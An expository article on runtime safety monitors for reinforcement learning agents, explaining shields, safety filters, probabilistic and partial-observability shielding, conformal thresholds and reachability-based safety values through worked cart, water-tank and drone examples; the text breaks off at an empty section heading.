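# Runtime safety monitors for reinforcement learning agents and how they represent the environment

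## Agents, environments and the monitor between them

A runtime safety monitor checks an autonomous agent's behaviour while the agent is running. The agent might be a delivery drone, a warehouse cart or the software that controls a water tank's valve. Whenever the agent proposes an action, the monitor checks whether that action could lead to harm, and allows it, blocks it, replaces it or raises an alarm. Monitors matter most for agents that learned their behaviour, because no engineer wrote the rules they follow, and proving in advance that a neural network will always act safely usually takes too much computation.

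Shields and safety filters are two kinds of monitor. A shield restricts or replaces the agent's actions, and its designers compute it from a formal model of the environment and a safety rule. A safety filter, usually meant for robots with continuous motion, passes the agent's proposed action or changes it to keep the system safe. Both need information about the environment as well as the agent, and a monitor cannot detect a danger that its representation of the environment leaves out.

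### Reinforcement learning and the limits of penalties

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, then receives a numerical reward and observes the new state. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which brought shields into reinforcement learning, defines this process as a set of states with one initial state, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards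 count.

Subtracting a penalty whenever a reinforcement learning agent does something dangerous makes it safer but doesn't guarantee safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that an agent has to explore to find out what its actions do, and that some of what it tries will be harmful. The agent also maximizes its average return, which can favor a policy that occasionally fails. Suppose a shortcut gains 5 points and fails once in a thousand times, at a penalty of 1,000. The risk of failure lowers the return by 1 point on average, so the best policy is to take the shortcut. A penalty of 10,000 would make it better to avoid the shortcut, but the agent would have to estimate the one-in-a-thousand chance correctly, and without a model of the environment it can only do that by failing a few times.

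In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) tested how well penalties keep agents safe. One agent had to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it, with a penalty of 1 for each hit and 1,000 for letting the ball stop bouncing. It learned to use few hits, about 48 in two minutes, but the ball could still stop bouncing. They then trained agents on five systems, including a car's cruise control and an industrial oil pump, with penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000. They repeated each training ten times and ran each resulting agent 1,000 times. Higher penalties made the agents safer but did not rule out violations.

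### Where the monitor sits

Alshiekh and colleagues described two positions for a monitor, or shield, between the agent and its environment. In pre-shielding, which they call preemptive shielding, the shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses from the rest. In post-shielding, or post-posed shielding, the agent chooses freely, and the shield passes on safe actions and replaces unsafe ones.

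Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the learning algorithm, but the algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several common algorithms do. Post-shielding doesn't require this and works even on an agent that has finished training. It complicates learning, however, because when the shield replaces an action, the outcome comes from a different action than the one the agent proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing the proposed action, which teaches the agent to avoid it but does not ensure that the final policy never proposes it. They also consider crediting the proposed action with the reward that the substitute earned, which leaves the agent no reason to stop proposing it. Under either scheme, the shield has to stay on after training. The *Communications of the ACM* article advises assigning the reward to the action that the shield chose.

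The terms "pre-shield" and "post-shield" are not used uniformly. Brorholt and colleagues call a shield a pre-shield if it is already active during training and a post-shield if engineers add it only afterwards. In their cruise-control test, the agent trained with a shield had a cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for an agent that was shielded only after training, by a shield that chose at random among the safe actions. The second agent had learned habits that the shield then kept interrupting. This is a good reason to turn a shield on early, but it doesn't show whether giving the agent a list of allowed actions works better than correcting the action it chooses.

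A monitor that replaces actions needs a source of replacements. Hsu, Hu and Fisac's review *The Safety Filter* (2023) describes the arrangement as a nominal policy that performs the task, a fallback policy such as braking, a check on the proposed action, and a scheme that decides when and how the fallback intervenes. Most existing filters intervene all or nothing, according to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026). One practical drawback, described in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that a shield that waits until the last moment can make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe region, as the agent pushes outwards and the shield pushes back.

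Some monitors only raise an alarm and leave the response to a driver, an operator or a separate emergency brake. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes one that warns a driver when another car is about to come too close. The value of such an alarm depends on how much time it leaves for a response.

### Agent state and environment features

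Hsu and colleagues use a single state for the robot and its environment, made up of all the variables needed to predict what happens next. For monitors, it helps to split this into the agent state and environment features. The agent state describes the agent itself, such as its position and speed, and the agent can usually measure it with its own sensors. Environment features are facts about the surroundings that are relevant to safety, which the agent has to observe, infer or get from its designers.

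*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) illustrates the difference with a simulated maze in which a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. The ball's position and velocity are given as four numbers, but a block in the maze appears only in the camera image. The researchers searched for pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block is, and in which the same push causes a collision in one scene but not in the other. They found 1,794 candidate pairs. A monitor that reads only the ball's four numbers must get one scene in every such pair wrong.

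Environment features come in three kinds:

- Where the dangers are: the position of a wall, a cliff edge or another vehicle.
- How the world responds to actions: the friction of a floor, or the wind that pushes a drone off its course.
- What counts as failure. Engineers write this down as a failure set, the states that the system must never enter.

Designers tend to set the last kind once and then overlook it, although it can differ from job to job. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) point out in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* that a safety rule may limit speed, acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) as well as position. Many other facts about the surroundings belong to none of the three kinds. A monitor can ignore the air temperature and the customer's address, for example, because neither affects whether a drone hits a building.

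### A cart, a block and a slippery floor

Suppose a cart is rolling at 2 m/s towards a block 3 m away. It can brake at 1 m/s² on a good floor but only 0.5 m/s² on a slippery one. A body that brakes at a constant rate a from a speed v stops after v²/(2a), so the cart needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m on the good floor and 4 m on the slippery one. It therefore stops 1 m short of the block on the good floor and hits it on the slippery one, even though it starts with the same position and speed. The monitor's verdict depends on two features of the environment, the distance to the block and the floor's grip.

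Road engineers use the same relation. The American highway officials' association AASHTO (1994) gives the braking distance on a slope as V²/(254(f ± G)), where V is the speed in km/h, f the coefficient of friction and G the grade. Nave, in *Stopping Distance for Auto*, puts the coefficient at about 0.8 for good tyres on a good road and says it may be much lower on wet, icy or oily surfaces. AASHTO bases its design values on wet roads. The cart's monitor could likewise treat every floor as slippery, but it would then brake unnecessarily on floors with good grip.

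The definition of failure can change the answer too. If the cart carries glassware and the safety rule also forbids braking harder than 0.5 m/s², full braking counts as a failure, and the cart needs 4 m to stop even on the good floor.

The slippery case also shows why a monitor has to look ahead. When the cart is 3 m from the block, it can no longer avoid a collision. Even if it immediately brakes as hard as it can, it reaches the block two seconds later at 1 m/s. A monitor that checked only for contact would not report the collision until it happened. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, raise this objection to older enforcement methods, which step in only when the observed behaviour starts to break the rule. Hsu and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that are not failures from the safe set, the states from which the system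 can avoid failure at all future times. At 3 m on the slippery floor, the cart has not failed, but it is outside the safe set.

Because a monitor evaluates actions, it must also account for the state that the proposed action would lead to. If it decides every half second and the nominal policy proposes holding 2 m/s until the next decision, the cart will travel 1 m in that time and must then be able to stop in the remaining distance.

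| Gap now | Good floor (stops in 2 m) | Slippery floor (stops in 4 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | Accept: 5 m left afterwards | Accept: 5 m left afterwards |
| 4.5 m | Accept: 3.5 m left afterwards | Refuse: 3.5 m is too little, but braking now still works |
| 2.5 m | Refuse: 1.5 m is too little, but braking now still works | Already lost, whatever the monitor does |

The monitor refuses these actions because it treats braking as the only way to avoid the block. A cart that can also steer might hold its speed for another half second and still get round the block, but a monitor that models only braking would not allow it. The word "hazard" has two meanings in this field. In the strict sense, it is an action after which nothing can avert failure. Where a monitor relies on a given fallback policy, it is an action after which that policy no longer averts failure. An ideal filter would refuse only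 hazards in the strict sense. Hsu and colleagues show that such a filter exists in principle but is intractable to compute for most robots of practical interest.

### Setting the threshold

For the cart, a formula separates safe from unsafe. A monitor trained on data typically produces a danger score instead, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the monitor refuses an action. If the threshold is too high, the monitor accepts unsafe actions (misses), and if it is too low, it blocks safe ones (false refusals).

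Conformal calibration sets the threshold using the danger scores that the monitor gives to hazards held out from training. The monitor then refuses every action that scores at or above the threshold. For n held-out hazards and a tolerated miss rate δ, Mootz and colleagues use the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. With 199 hazards and a 5% target, k is 0.05 × 200 = 10, so the threshold is the 10th smallest score. Their experiment used 598 hazards and a 2% target, so k was 11.98 rounded down, or 11.

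This works because a new hazard's score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in a ranking with the 199 old ones, provided nothing sets the new hazard apart. The monitor misses the hazard only if its score is among the lowest ten, and ten places in 200 are 5%. The same bound holds for a poor score, but the monitor then refuses more safe actions. When Mootz and colleagues gave a classifier only the ball's position and velocity, it refused 56% of the safe actions at the 2% level. The same kind of classifier refused 26% when it was also given the block's position.

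The method needs few examples, which is useful when each one is a crash that somebody had to stage or simulate. A 5% target requires at least 19 hazard examples. With fewer, k falls to zero and the monitor can meet the target only by refusing everything. Luo and colleagues find that about 30 are enough for a usable warning system.

The method requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out hazards and the new one must be equally likely. Roughly, new cases have to resemble the held-out ones. If engineers calibrate the cart's monitor on a good floor and then send the cart onto a slippery one, a gap of 3 m will still get the low score that was right for the good floor, and the miss rate may climb far above 5%. A subtler mismatch arises when the calibration hazards come from random actions but a planner proposes the actions in use. Mootz and colleagues calibrated with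 random actions and leave the extension to planner-proposed actions to future work.

Even when the condition holds, the 5% is an average over hazards. If a cart encounters a hundred hazards, the monitor will miss up to five on average, and these misses may come in clusters. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to a single driver, who will rarely face more than one imminent collision, but matters more to a company with a large fleet.

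### Four ways to represent the surroundings

Existing monitors obtain their environment features in four main ways. Shields use a model that keeps only the safety-relevant features, and their designers search it in advance for actions that could make failure unavoidable. Safety functions take the sensed surroundings as input, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and return a number whose sign indicates whether the agent can still avoid failure. Latent filters learn the features from camera images, which a neural network compresses into a short list of numbers called a latent. Behaviour-based monitors predict failure from the agent's own signals, without a description of the surroundings. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses the reward the agent expects from each available action.

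## Shields computed from a model of the safety-relevant features

The idea of searching a model in advance for unsafe actions comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. A program searches through every future that the model allows.

The search covers every situation in the model, including those nobody thought to test, whereas testing can reveal failures but can't show that there are none. The calculation doesn't depend on how the agent makes its decisions, so the same shield works for an untrained neural network, a trained one and any replacement. It also works from the first step of training, when the agent is still trying actions at random. Engineers who disagree about whether a shield is good enough can debate the written rule and model instead of a network's weights.

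### Dropping the features that don't affect safety

A complete model of a delivery drone's surroundings would be far too large to search. Suppose the drone can be in 100 places, deliver to 50 addresses and fly at 20 different air temperatures. The model then has 100 × 50 × 20 = 100,000 states. A shield against collisions can ignore the address and the temperature, so its model needs only 100 states, one for each place. This reduced model is a safety abstraction, which keeps only the features the safety rule depends on. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that engineers can often compute a shield from such a model even when the same methods cannot find the best route. The article puts the current limit at billions of states and notes that real applications may need far more.

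In Alshiekh and colleagues' formal version, a labelling function labels each full state according to whether certain propositions are true, such as "the water level is above 99 litres". A finite-state machine then describes which sequences of actions and labels can occur. It must include every sequence that happens in reality, and may include some that never do.

The main example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the inlet valve is open. The agent controls the valve and has to learn how to keep the heating bill low, which is hard because nobody knows exactly how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The shield's model needs only the water level, the valve and the ranges of the two flows. It leaves out the heater and the probability of each flow rate.

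### From a safety rule to a list of allowed actions

Designers usually write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". For the tank, G(level > 0) and G(level < 100) require that it never runs dry or overflows. A further rule protects the valve from wear by making it keep each setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, half of that rule is

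G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for two more steps. The same rule applies with "open" and "closed" swapped.

Software can translate such a rule into an automaton, a machine that reads events one step at a time and keeps track of just enough of the past to detect a violation. For the valve rule, the automaton has to track the valve's current setting and how recently that setting changed. It enters an error state when the events break the rule.

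The next step combines the automaton with the model of the environment. Each combined state pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the model, so a rule that depends on the past, such as whether the valve changed less than three seconds ago, becomes a list of states to avoid. For the tank, the combination has 602 states.

The program treats this combination as a game between the agent, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses among the outcomes that the model allows. Water and wind don't have intentions, of course. Treating them as an opponent is a way to make sure that the shield allows for the worst outcome. The program then works backwards from failure:

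1. It marks every state that breaks the rule.
2. It adds every state in which each of the agent's actions has at least one possible outcome that is already marked.
3. It repeats step 2 until there is nothing left to add.

The environment can force a failure from any marked state, whatever the agent does. The remaining states make up the winning region. The shield allows an action only if all of its possible outcomes lie in the winning region, so the agent always has a safe action at the next step. Computation time grows linearly with the size of the combined model.

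For the tank, the resulting shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could add 3 × 2 = 6 litres if nothing flows out. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it means losing up to 3 litres before it can open again. Both thresholds follow from the flow rates and the valve rule rather than from an engineer's choice.

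Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that a shield built this way blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far. If the tank's shield seems too strict, the cause is therefore the model, perhaps because the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second. Making the shield more permissive would require better measurements rather than a better search.

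### A drone in the wind

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains the backward search with a drone that flies over a grid in a southwest wind. In a small version of the example, column 5 of the grid has buildings in rows A to C. Row D, the northernmost, is clear, and the drone is safe once it gets there. At each step the drone flies one cell north or east, but the wind may push it one cell diagonally northeast instead. The table gives the moves the shield allows in each cell.

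| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row D | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Row C | North, east | North, east | North, east | North | Building |
| Row B | North, east | North, east | North | None (round 1) | Building |
| Row A | North, east | North | None (round 2) | None (round 1) | Building |

In the first round, the search marks cells 4A and 4B. From 4A, flying east hits a building, and flying north does too if the wind pushes the drone into 5B. Cell 4B has the same problem one row up. Cell 4C is safe, because flying north from there leads to row D with or without the wind.

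The second round marks 3A, although it is two columns away from the nearest building. From 3A, the wind can turn either move into a diagonal one that ends in 4B, which the first round marked as dangerous. The third round marks nothing new, so the search stops. The shield now blocks the drone from flying east from 2A, two moves before any collision could happen.

The result depends on which actions the model includes. Adding actions for the drone, such as hovering or turning back, might make some of the marked cells safe and cannot make any other cell dangerous. Adding possible gusts can only enlarge the dangerous area.

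### Allowing a small risk

The worst-case search treats unlikely outcomes the same as likely ones. It marks 3A as dangerous even though a drone there hits a building only if the wind pushes it off course twice in a row. In a city with other aircraft and imperfect motors, a shield that allows no risk may block every action.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced a version that uses probabilities, which it computes by probabilistic model checking. Let xₕ(s) be the lowest probability of failure within h steps from state s, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible. It is 1 if s is already a failure. For any other state, x₀(s) = 0 and

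xₕ(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · xₕ₋₁(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The formula averages the risk over the possible outcomes of each action and takes the action with the lowest average. The risk of a particular action is the same sum without the minimum. A shield with threshold ε allows every action whose risk is at most ε.

Suppose the wind pushes the drone off course in 5% of moves. Flying north from 4B leads to the safe cell 4C with probability 0.95 and into a building with probability 0.05, so the risk is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Flying east from 4B is certain to end in a collision, so x(4B) = 0.05. The risk of flying north from 3A is then 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400. Flying east from 3A usually leads to 4A, where the best move has a risk of 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975. The risk of flying east from 3A is 0.95 × 0.0975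 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.095.

| Cell and move | Risk | ε = 0 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3A, north | 0.0025 | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| 3B, east | 0.0475 | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| 4B, north | 0.05 | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| 3A, east | 0.095 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The number of steps h, called the horizon, also matters. If it is too short, the calculation misses later dangers. Flying north from 4A has a risk of 5% over one step but 9.75% over two. If the horizon is unlimited, a small risk that recurs at every step will almost certainly lead to a failure eventually, so the shield would be nearly as strict as one that accepts no risk. The article suggests setting h to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes.

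If no action meets the threshold, the shield needs a fallback, such as landing or taking the least risky action. The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the agent's total risk over several decisions can exceed ε.

### Two drone demonstrations

The *Communications of the ACM* article reports tests of both kinds of shield on simulated drones. In one demonstration, a drone has to deliver a package without hitting a building or a second drone. The shield's model assumes that the second drone is trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee holds however that drone flies. The shielded and unshielded agents both received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for each safety violation and a small penalty for each step.

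Over five runs, the shielded agent never broke the safety rule, and it learned the task much faster than the unshielded agent. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but only after many violations. The hard part of this task is avoiding the other drone, and because the shield handled that, the shielded agent only had to learn the route.

In the other demonstration, the drone flies alone, and each cell has its own wind direction. The wind displaces the drone with a probability of 5%. The researchers computed shields with a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations during training. Without a shield, the agent learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap where it ran a relatively high risk of hitting a building. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings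 but kept a little further from them. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way round them, which took longer and received less reward.

The agents whose shields allowed some risk also learned faster and earned more than both the unshielded agent and the one with a threshold of 0. This suggests that a moderately strict shield can help an agent learn by keeping it away from routes that aren't worth exploring. However, the designers of these small grids knew exactly how the wind and the drones could move, so the demonstrations don't test what happens when a shield's model is wrong.

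### Shields from 2017 to 2023

The first experiments with shielded reinforcement learning used similarly small problems. Alshiekh and colleagues tried their method on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. Each shield took two seconds or less to compute in the cases where they report a time. The car had to drive around a block without hitting a wall, and the only information its shield used about the surroundings was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

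Probabilistic shields made it possible to handle problems where no action is perfectly safe. In their survey, Könighofer and colleagues describe a later project in which researchers wrote 43 safety properties for 31 Atari games and produced the safest Atari agents available at the time. They also describe a method that analyses only the next few steps while the agent is carrying out its last decision. This avoids computing the whole shield in advance, which can take a long time and produce an enormous table. However, the analysis is not guaranteed to finish in time, so the method suits agents that can safely stop and wait.

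All of these shields require the current state as input. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) covers agents that can observe only part of it. The method keeps a list of the states that the agent could be in, called the belief support. After each action and observation, it removes the states that the observation rules out and adds those that the agent could have moved to. The backward search runs over these lists instead of single states.

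Suppose the drone in the wind can't tell whether it is in 2B or 3B. Flying east is safe from 2B but not from 3B, so a shield that accepts no risk allows only north. An agent that can scan its surroundings may be able to rule out some of its possible positions, so that the shield allows more moves. In one test task, where the agent has to evade moving robots, the shield at one point blocked two directions and the agent scanned instead.

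The method requires a model of which transitions and observations are possible, but not of how likely they are. Carr and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that two beliefs with the same set of possible states are either both safe or both unsafe, whatever the probabilities. If the rule is only to avoid certain states, the model may include transitions that never occur, as long as it doesn't omit any that do.

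They tested the shields on six grid tasks, with 5,000 training episodes each and at most one violation per episode. The table gives the average number of violations for one of the learning algorithms.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
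| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The agent whose shield was phased out had learned most, but not all, of the safe behaviour, so phasing out a shield is an option only where an occasional failure is acceptable. Carr and colleagues also gave some agents the list of possible states without a shield. These agents often learned faster but still broke the rule, because the list doesn't show what each action could lead to.

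A shield doesn't make an agent good at its task. In the evasion task, an agent that chose randomly among the actions the shield allowed reached its goal only 8% of the time.

### A tool that writes the model

Few reinforcement learning researchers use shields, partly because building one requires a specialised modelling language and a lot of programming. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents two tools meant to change this. TempestPy computes shields and connects them to standard Python training programs. MiniGridSafe extends MiniGrid, a popular collection of grid-world tasks, with slippery tiles, unreliable controls and other moving agents.

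The software translates a MiniGridSafe task into PRISM, a language for probabilistic models, so the user doesn't have to write a model. It then calculates the risk of every action in every state. The user sets a threshold, and TempestPy gives the agent a list of allowed actions at each step. If no action meets the threshold, it allows only the least risky ones. When the task includes other agents, the software calculates the risk as if they will do whatever is worst for safety.

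Pranger and Könighofer tested the tools on two tasks, with five training runs for each setting. In the first, an agent must cross slippery tiles beside a pool of lava, with a 10% chance of sliding north or south, depending on how the tile slopes. With a shield at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned a high reward early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

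In the second task, the agent must reach a goal without being caught by an adversary that patrols a fixed route. The researchers set the threshold to 0. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the adversary, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it effectively.

The automatic translation works because a MiniGridSafe task is a computer program that already contains the exact rules of its environment. Users still have to write the model themselves for other environments, including those with no such program, such as a warehouse. They also have to write a function that converts the agent's observations into states of the model. TempestPy stores every state individually, which limits it to small problems. Pranger and Könighofer plan to replace this storage method with a more compact one and to add translators for robotics simulators.

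### Someone has to supply the model

The most common objection to shields is that their guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. A shield that assumes good grip can let the cart from the earlier example hit the block on a slippery floor, even though the shield's calculation is correct.

When Alshiekh and colleagues combine the safety rule with the model, they count it as a win for the agent whenever the environment does something the model excludes. They must do this because no strategy could guard against arbitrary events. As a result, if a faulty valve lets 3 litres per second into the tank, the proof no longer guarantees safety.

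Alshiekh and colleagues accept that the need for a model is the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable. If an action is safe in some states and unsafe in others, the shield needs information to distinguish those states. The argument is convincing about the need for this information, because other kinds of monitor also need it, whether it comes from sensors, training data or an engineer. But it doesn't follow that a hand-written model is the best source.

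The model can be rough. The tank's shield needs only upper and lower limits for the flows, and the shields of Carr and colleagues need no probabilities. An engineer who is unsure about the floor can include both good and poor grip as possible outcomes, though the shield will then refuse more safe actions. Researchers have also computed shields from transition probabilities learned from data, as in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Rough models work well for machines whose limits engineers can measure, such as valves and brakes. They are less useful for a pavement full of pedestrians, where a model that includes everything a person might do could leave the robot with no safe action except standing still.

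### Cameras that misread the state

A second objection is that a shield can fail if it is given the wrong state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a shield can keep the agent out of states marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the vision system mistakes a glass door for an open corridor, the shield will look up the wrong state and allow the robot to drive on.

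Early experiments avoided this problem by reading the safety-relevant features directly from a simulator, which a robot in a real building cannot do. In the Seaquest test, the agent controlled a submarine and saw only the screen images. The shield had to make the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and it read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers from the simulator.

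The belief supports of Carr and colleagues offer a partial answer, because they list all the states that are possible. They work well when each observation rules out most states. However, an image classifier may occasionally confuse almost any two states, so the list stays long. A state with a probability of 49% also counts as much as one with 0.01%.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use labelled examples to measure how often the agent's vision system reports each observation in each true state. Since the number of examples is limited, they use a range for each rate instead of a single value. The shield then calculates a range for the probability that the agent is in each state, and allows an action only if it is likely enough to be safe even at the unfavourable end of the range.

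In their worked example, there are two possible states, and the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The camera then reports an observation that occurs 70% to 90% of the time in state 1 and 20% to 40% of the time in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible probability of state 1 is now

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 0.54,

and a similar calculation gives a highest value of about 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, a shield that requires a probability of at least 0.6 blocks it. A shield that used a single value from the middle of the range would have allowed it.

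Scarbro and Mangal tested this on a simulated aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a taxiway, using error rates from a real vision system. Each run lasted 20 steps and could end in a failure or get stuck because the shield blocked every action. The belief-support shield found no safe strategy and blocked almost every run from the start. With the new shield at its safest setting, 25.5% of runs failed and 21.5% got stuck. With a simpler shield that used single values instead of ranges, 35.5% failed and 15.5% got stuck.

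Allowing for uncertainty about the error rates helps, but the shield still fails in a quarter of short runs, which is far from safe. The formal guarantee is even weaker, because if each step is safe with a probability of at least 0.9, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The full calculation was practical on models with 16 and 50 states but not on those with 82 and 344.

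*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) instead replaces the vision system's single answer with a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. When Scarbro and Mangal tested this on a version of the taxiing task, the agent failed in 12.5% of runs at the safest setting but got stuck in 85.5%. Neither method accounts for a vision system that makes more errors in use than on the labelled examples, for instance because the taxiway is wet and reflects the sun.

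### Continuous motion and the missing safe action

Real robots have continuous positions and speeds, which designers have to round off if they want to use a grid. Könighofer and colleagues explain that finding the most permissive shield for a continuous system is undecidable in general, so no program can solve every case.

The rules can also conflict in some situations, so that every action breaks at least one of them. For finite models, the backward search prevents this by keeping the agent in states where a safe action exists. With continuous states, designers need another way to check that the shield will always have an action to offer. Rules that pass this check are called realizable.

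Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, run the check before the robot is switched on. They write the rules in an extension of temporal logic that handles real numbers, and allow only rules in which the current values and the chosen action determine the relevant next values. They prove that the check always finishes with an answer for rules of this kind.

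The test robot must steer around obstacles without a map. It measures distances with lidar, which sends beams of light in fixed directions. The collision rule combines these distances with the robot's width and how it moves and turns. If a beam hits something in the robot's path, the robot must not drive as far as that obstacle, and if something is too close on one side, it must not turn that way. When the agent proposes an action that breaks a rule, the shield can choose the closest action that doesn't.

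With this rule alone, robots tended to move back and forth in front of an obstacle without making progress. The researchers therefore added a rule against repeating a recent action in the same place. The two rules can then contradict each other, because the robot may already have tried every action that avoids a collision. How often that happens depends on how many past actions the shield stores and how finely it distinguishes between them.

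With 100 stored actions and a coarse grid of 3 cells for comparing them, the shield ran out of allowed actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With a finer grid of 30 cells, it never ran out in 500 episodes, but the formal check proved that it could still leave the robot without an allowed action.

Kim and colleagues then used a setting that passed the check. A well-trained agent that had collided in 3% of runs no longer collided, and its success rate rose from 87% to 92%. They also tested an agent that drove blind because it received no lidar data, while its shield still used the lidar. Its collision rate fell from 78% to 1%, and its success rate rose from 22% to 69%.

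The remaining 1% doesn't contradict the proof, which guarantees only that the robot always has an action that satisfies the rules. The rules refer to the distances the lidar measures, and Kim and colleagues attribute the collisions to the lidar having too few beams to detect everything around the robot.

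## Safety functions that take the sensed surroundings as input

A shield's designers have to describe the environment before the agent starts work, but a robot that enters unfamiliar buildings needs a monitor that can use whatever its sensors find there. Control theory offers such a monitor. It uses the robot's physics to determine which states the robot can recover from, and sensors to locate the obstacles. The physics changes little from one building to the next, so engineers can do the computationally intensive work on recoverable states in advance.

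The result is a safety value function V(x | o), where x is the agent's state and o is the observation, such as a lidar scan. The bar means the monitor treats o as fixed until the next observation arrives. The agent can still avoid failure if V is positive, but not if it is negative.

### From distance to safety value

The calculation starts with a failure function l(x), which is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. For collisions, designers usually choose the signed distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative inside the obstacle. For the cart, l(x) is the gap between the cart and the block.

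The safety value V(x) is the smallest value that l will take from now on if the robot acts as safely as it can. It satisfies the recursion

V(x) = min{l(x), maxᵤ V(f(x, u))},

where f(x, u) is the state that follows when the robot takes action u in state x. The robot's margin is either its present margin or the best one it can get from the next state, whichever is smaller.

The cart's safest action is to brake as hard as possible. The table shows the cart braking this way from 2 m/s, starting with a gap of 3 m.

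| Time | Good floor | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3 m, at 2 m/s | 3 m, at 2 m/s |
| 1 s | 1.5 m, at 1 m/s | 1.25 m, at 1.5 m/s |
| 2 s | 1 m, stopped | 0 m, at 1 m/s |
| 3 s | 1 m, stopped | −0.75 m, at 0.5 m/s |
| 4 s | 1 m, stopped | −1 m, stopped |

The safety value is the smallest gap in each column, so it is 1 m on the good floor and −1 m on the slippery one. (The negative gaps describe where the cart would go if the block didn't stop it.) The formula gap − v²/(2a), which subtracts the braking distance from the gap, gives the same two numbers.

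The states with a negative value form the backward reachable tube. At 2 m/s, the tube contains every gap below 2 m on the good floor and every gap below 4 m on the slippery one. The monitor checks a proposed action by evaluating V at the state the action leads to, and rejects the action if V is negative there.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the continuous-time version of this calculation. It resembles the backward search behind a shield, but gives every state a margin instead of marking some states as dangerous. It can also account for the worst-case disturbance d, which changes the second term of the recursion to maxᵤ min_d V(f(x, u, d)).

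The standard method solves the problem on a grid of states, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) puts the usual limit at five or six variables, with computing times of seconds to minutes. Each solution also holds for only one arrangement of obstacles, so a robot would have to recompute it after every scan, and at 2 m/s it would travel several metres before the computation finished.

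### Two ways to intervene

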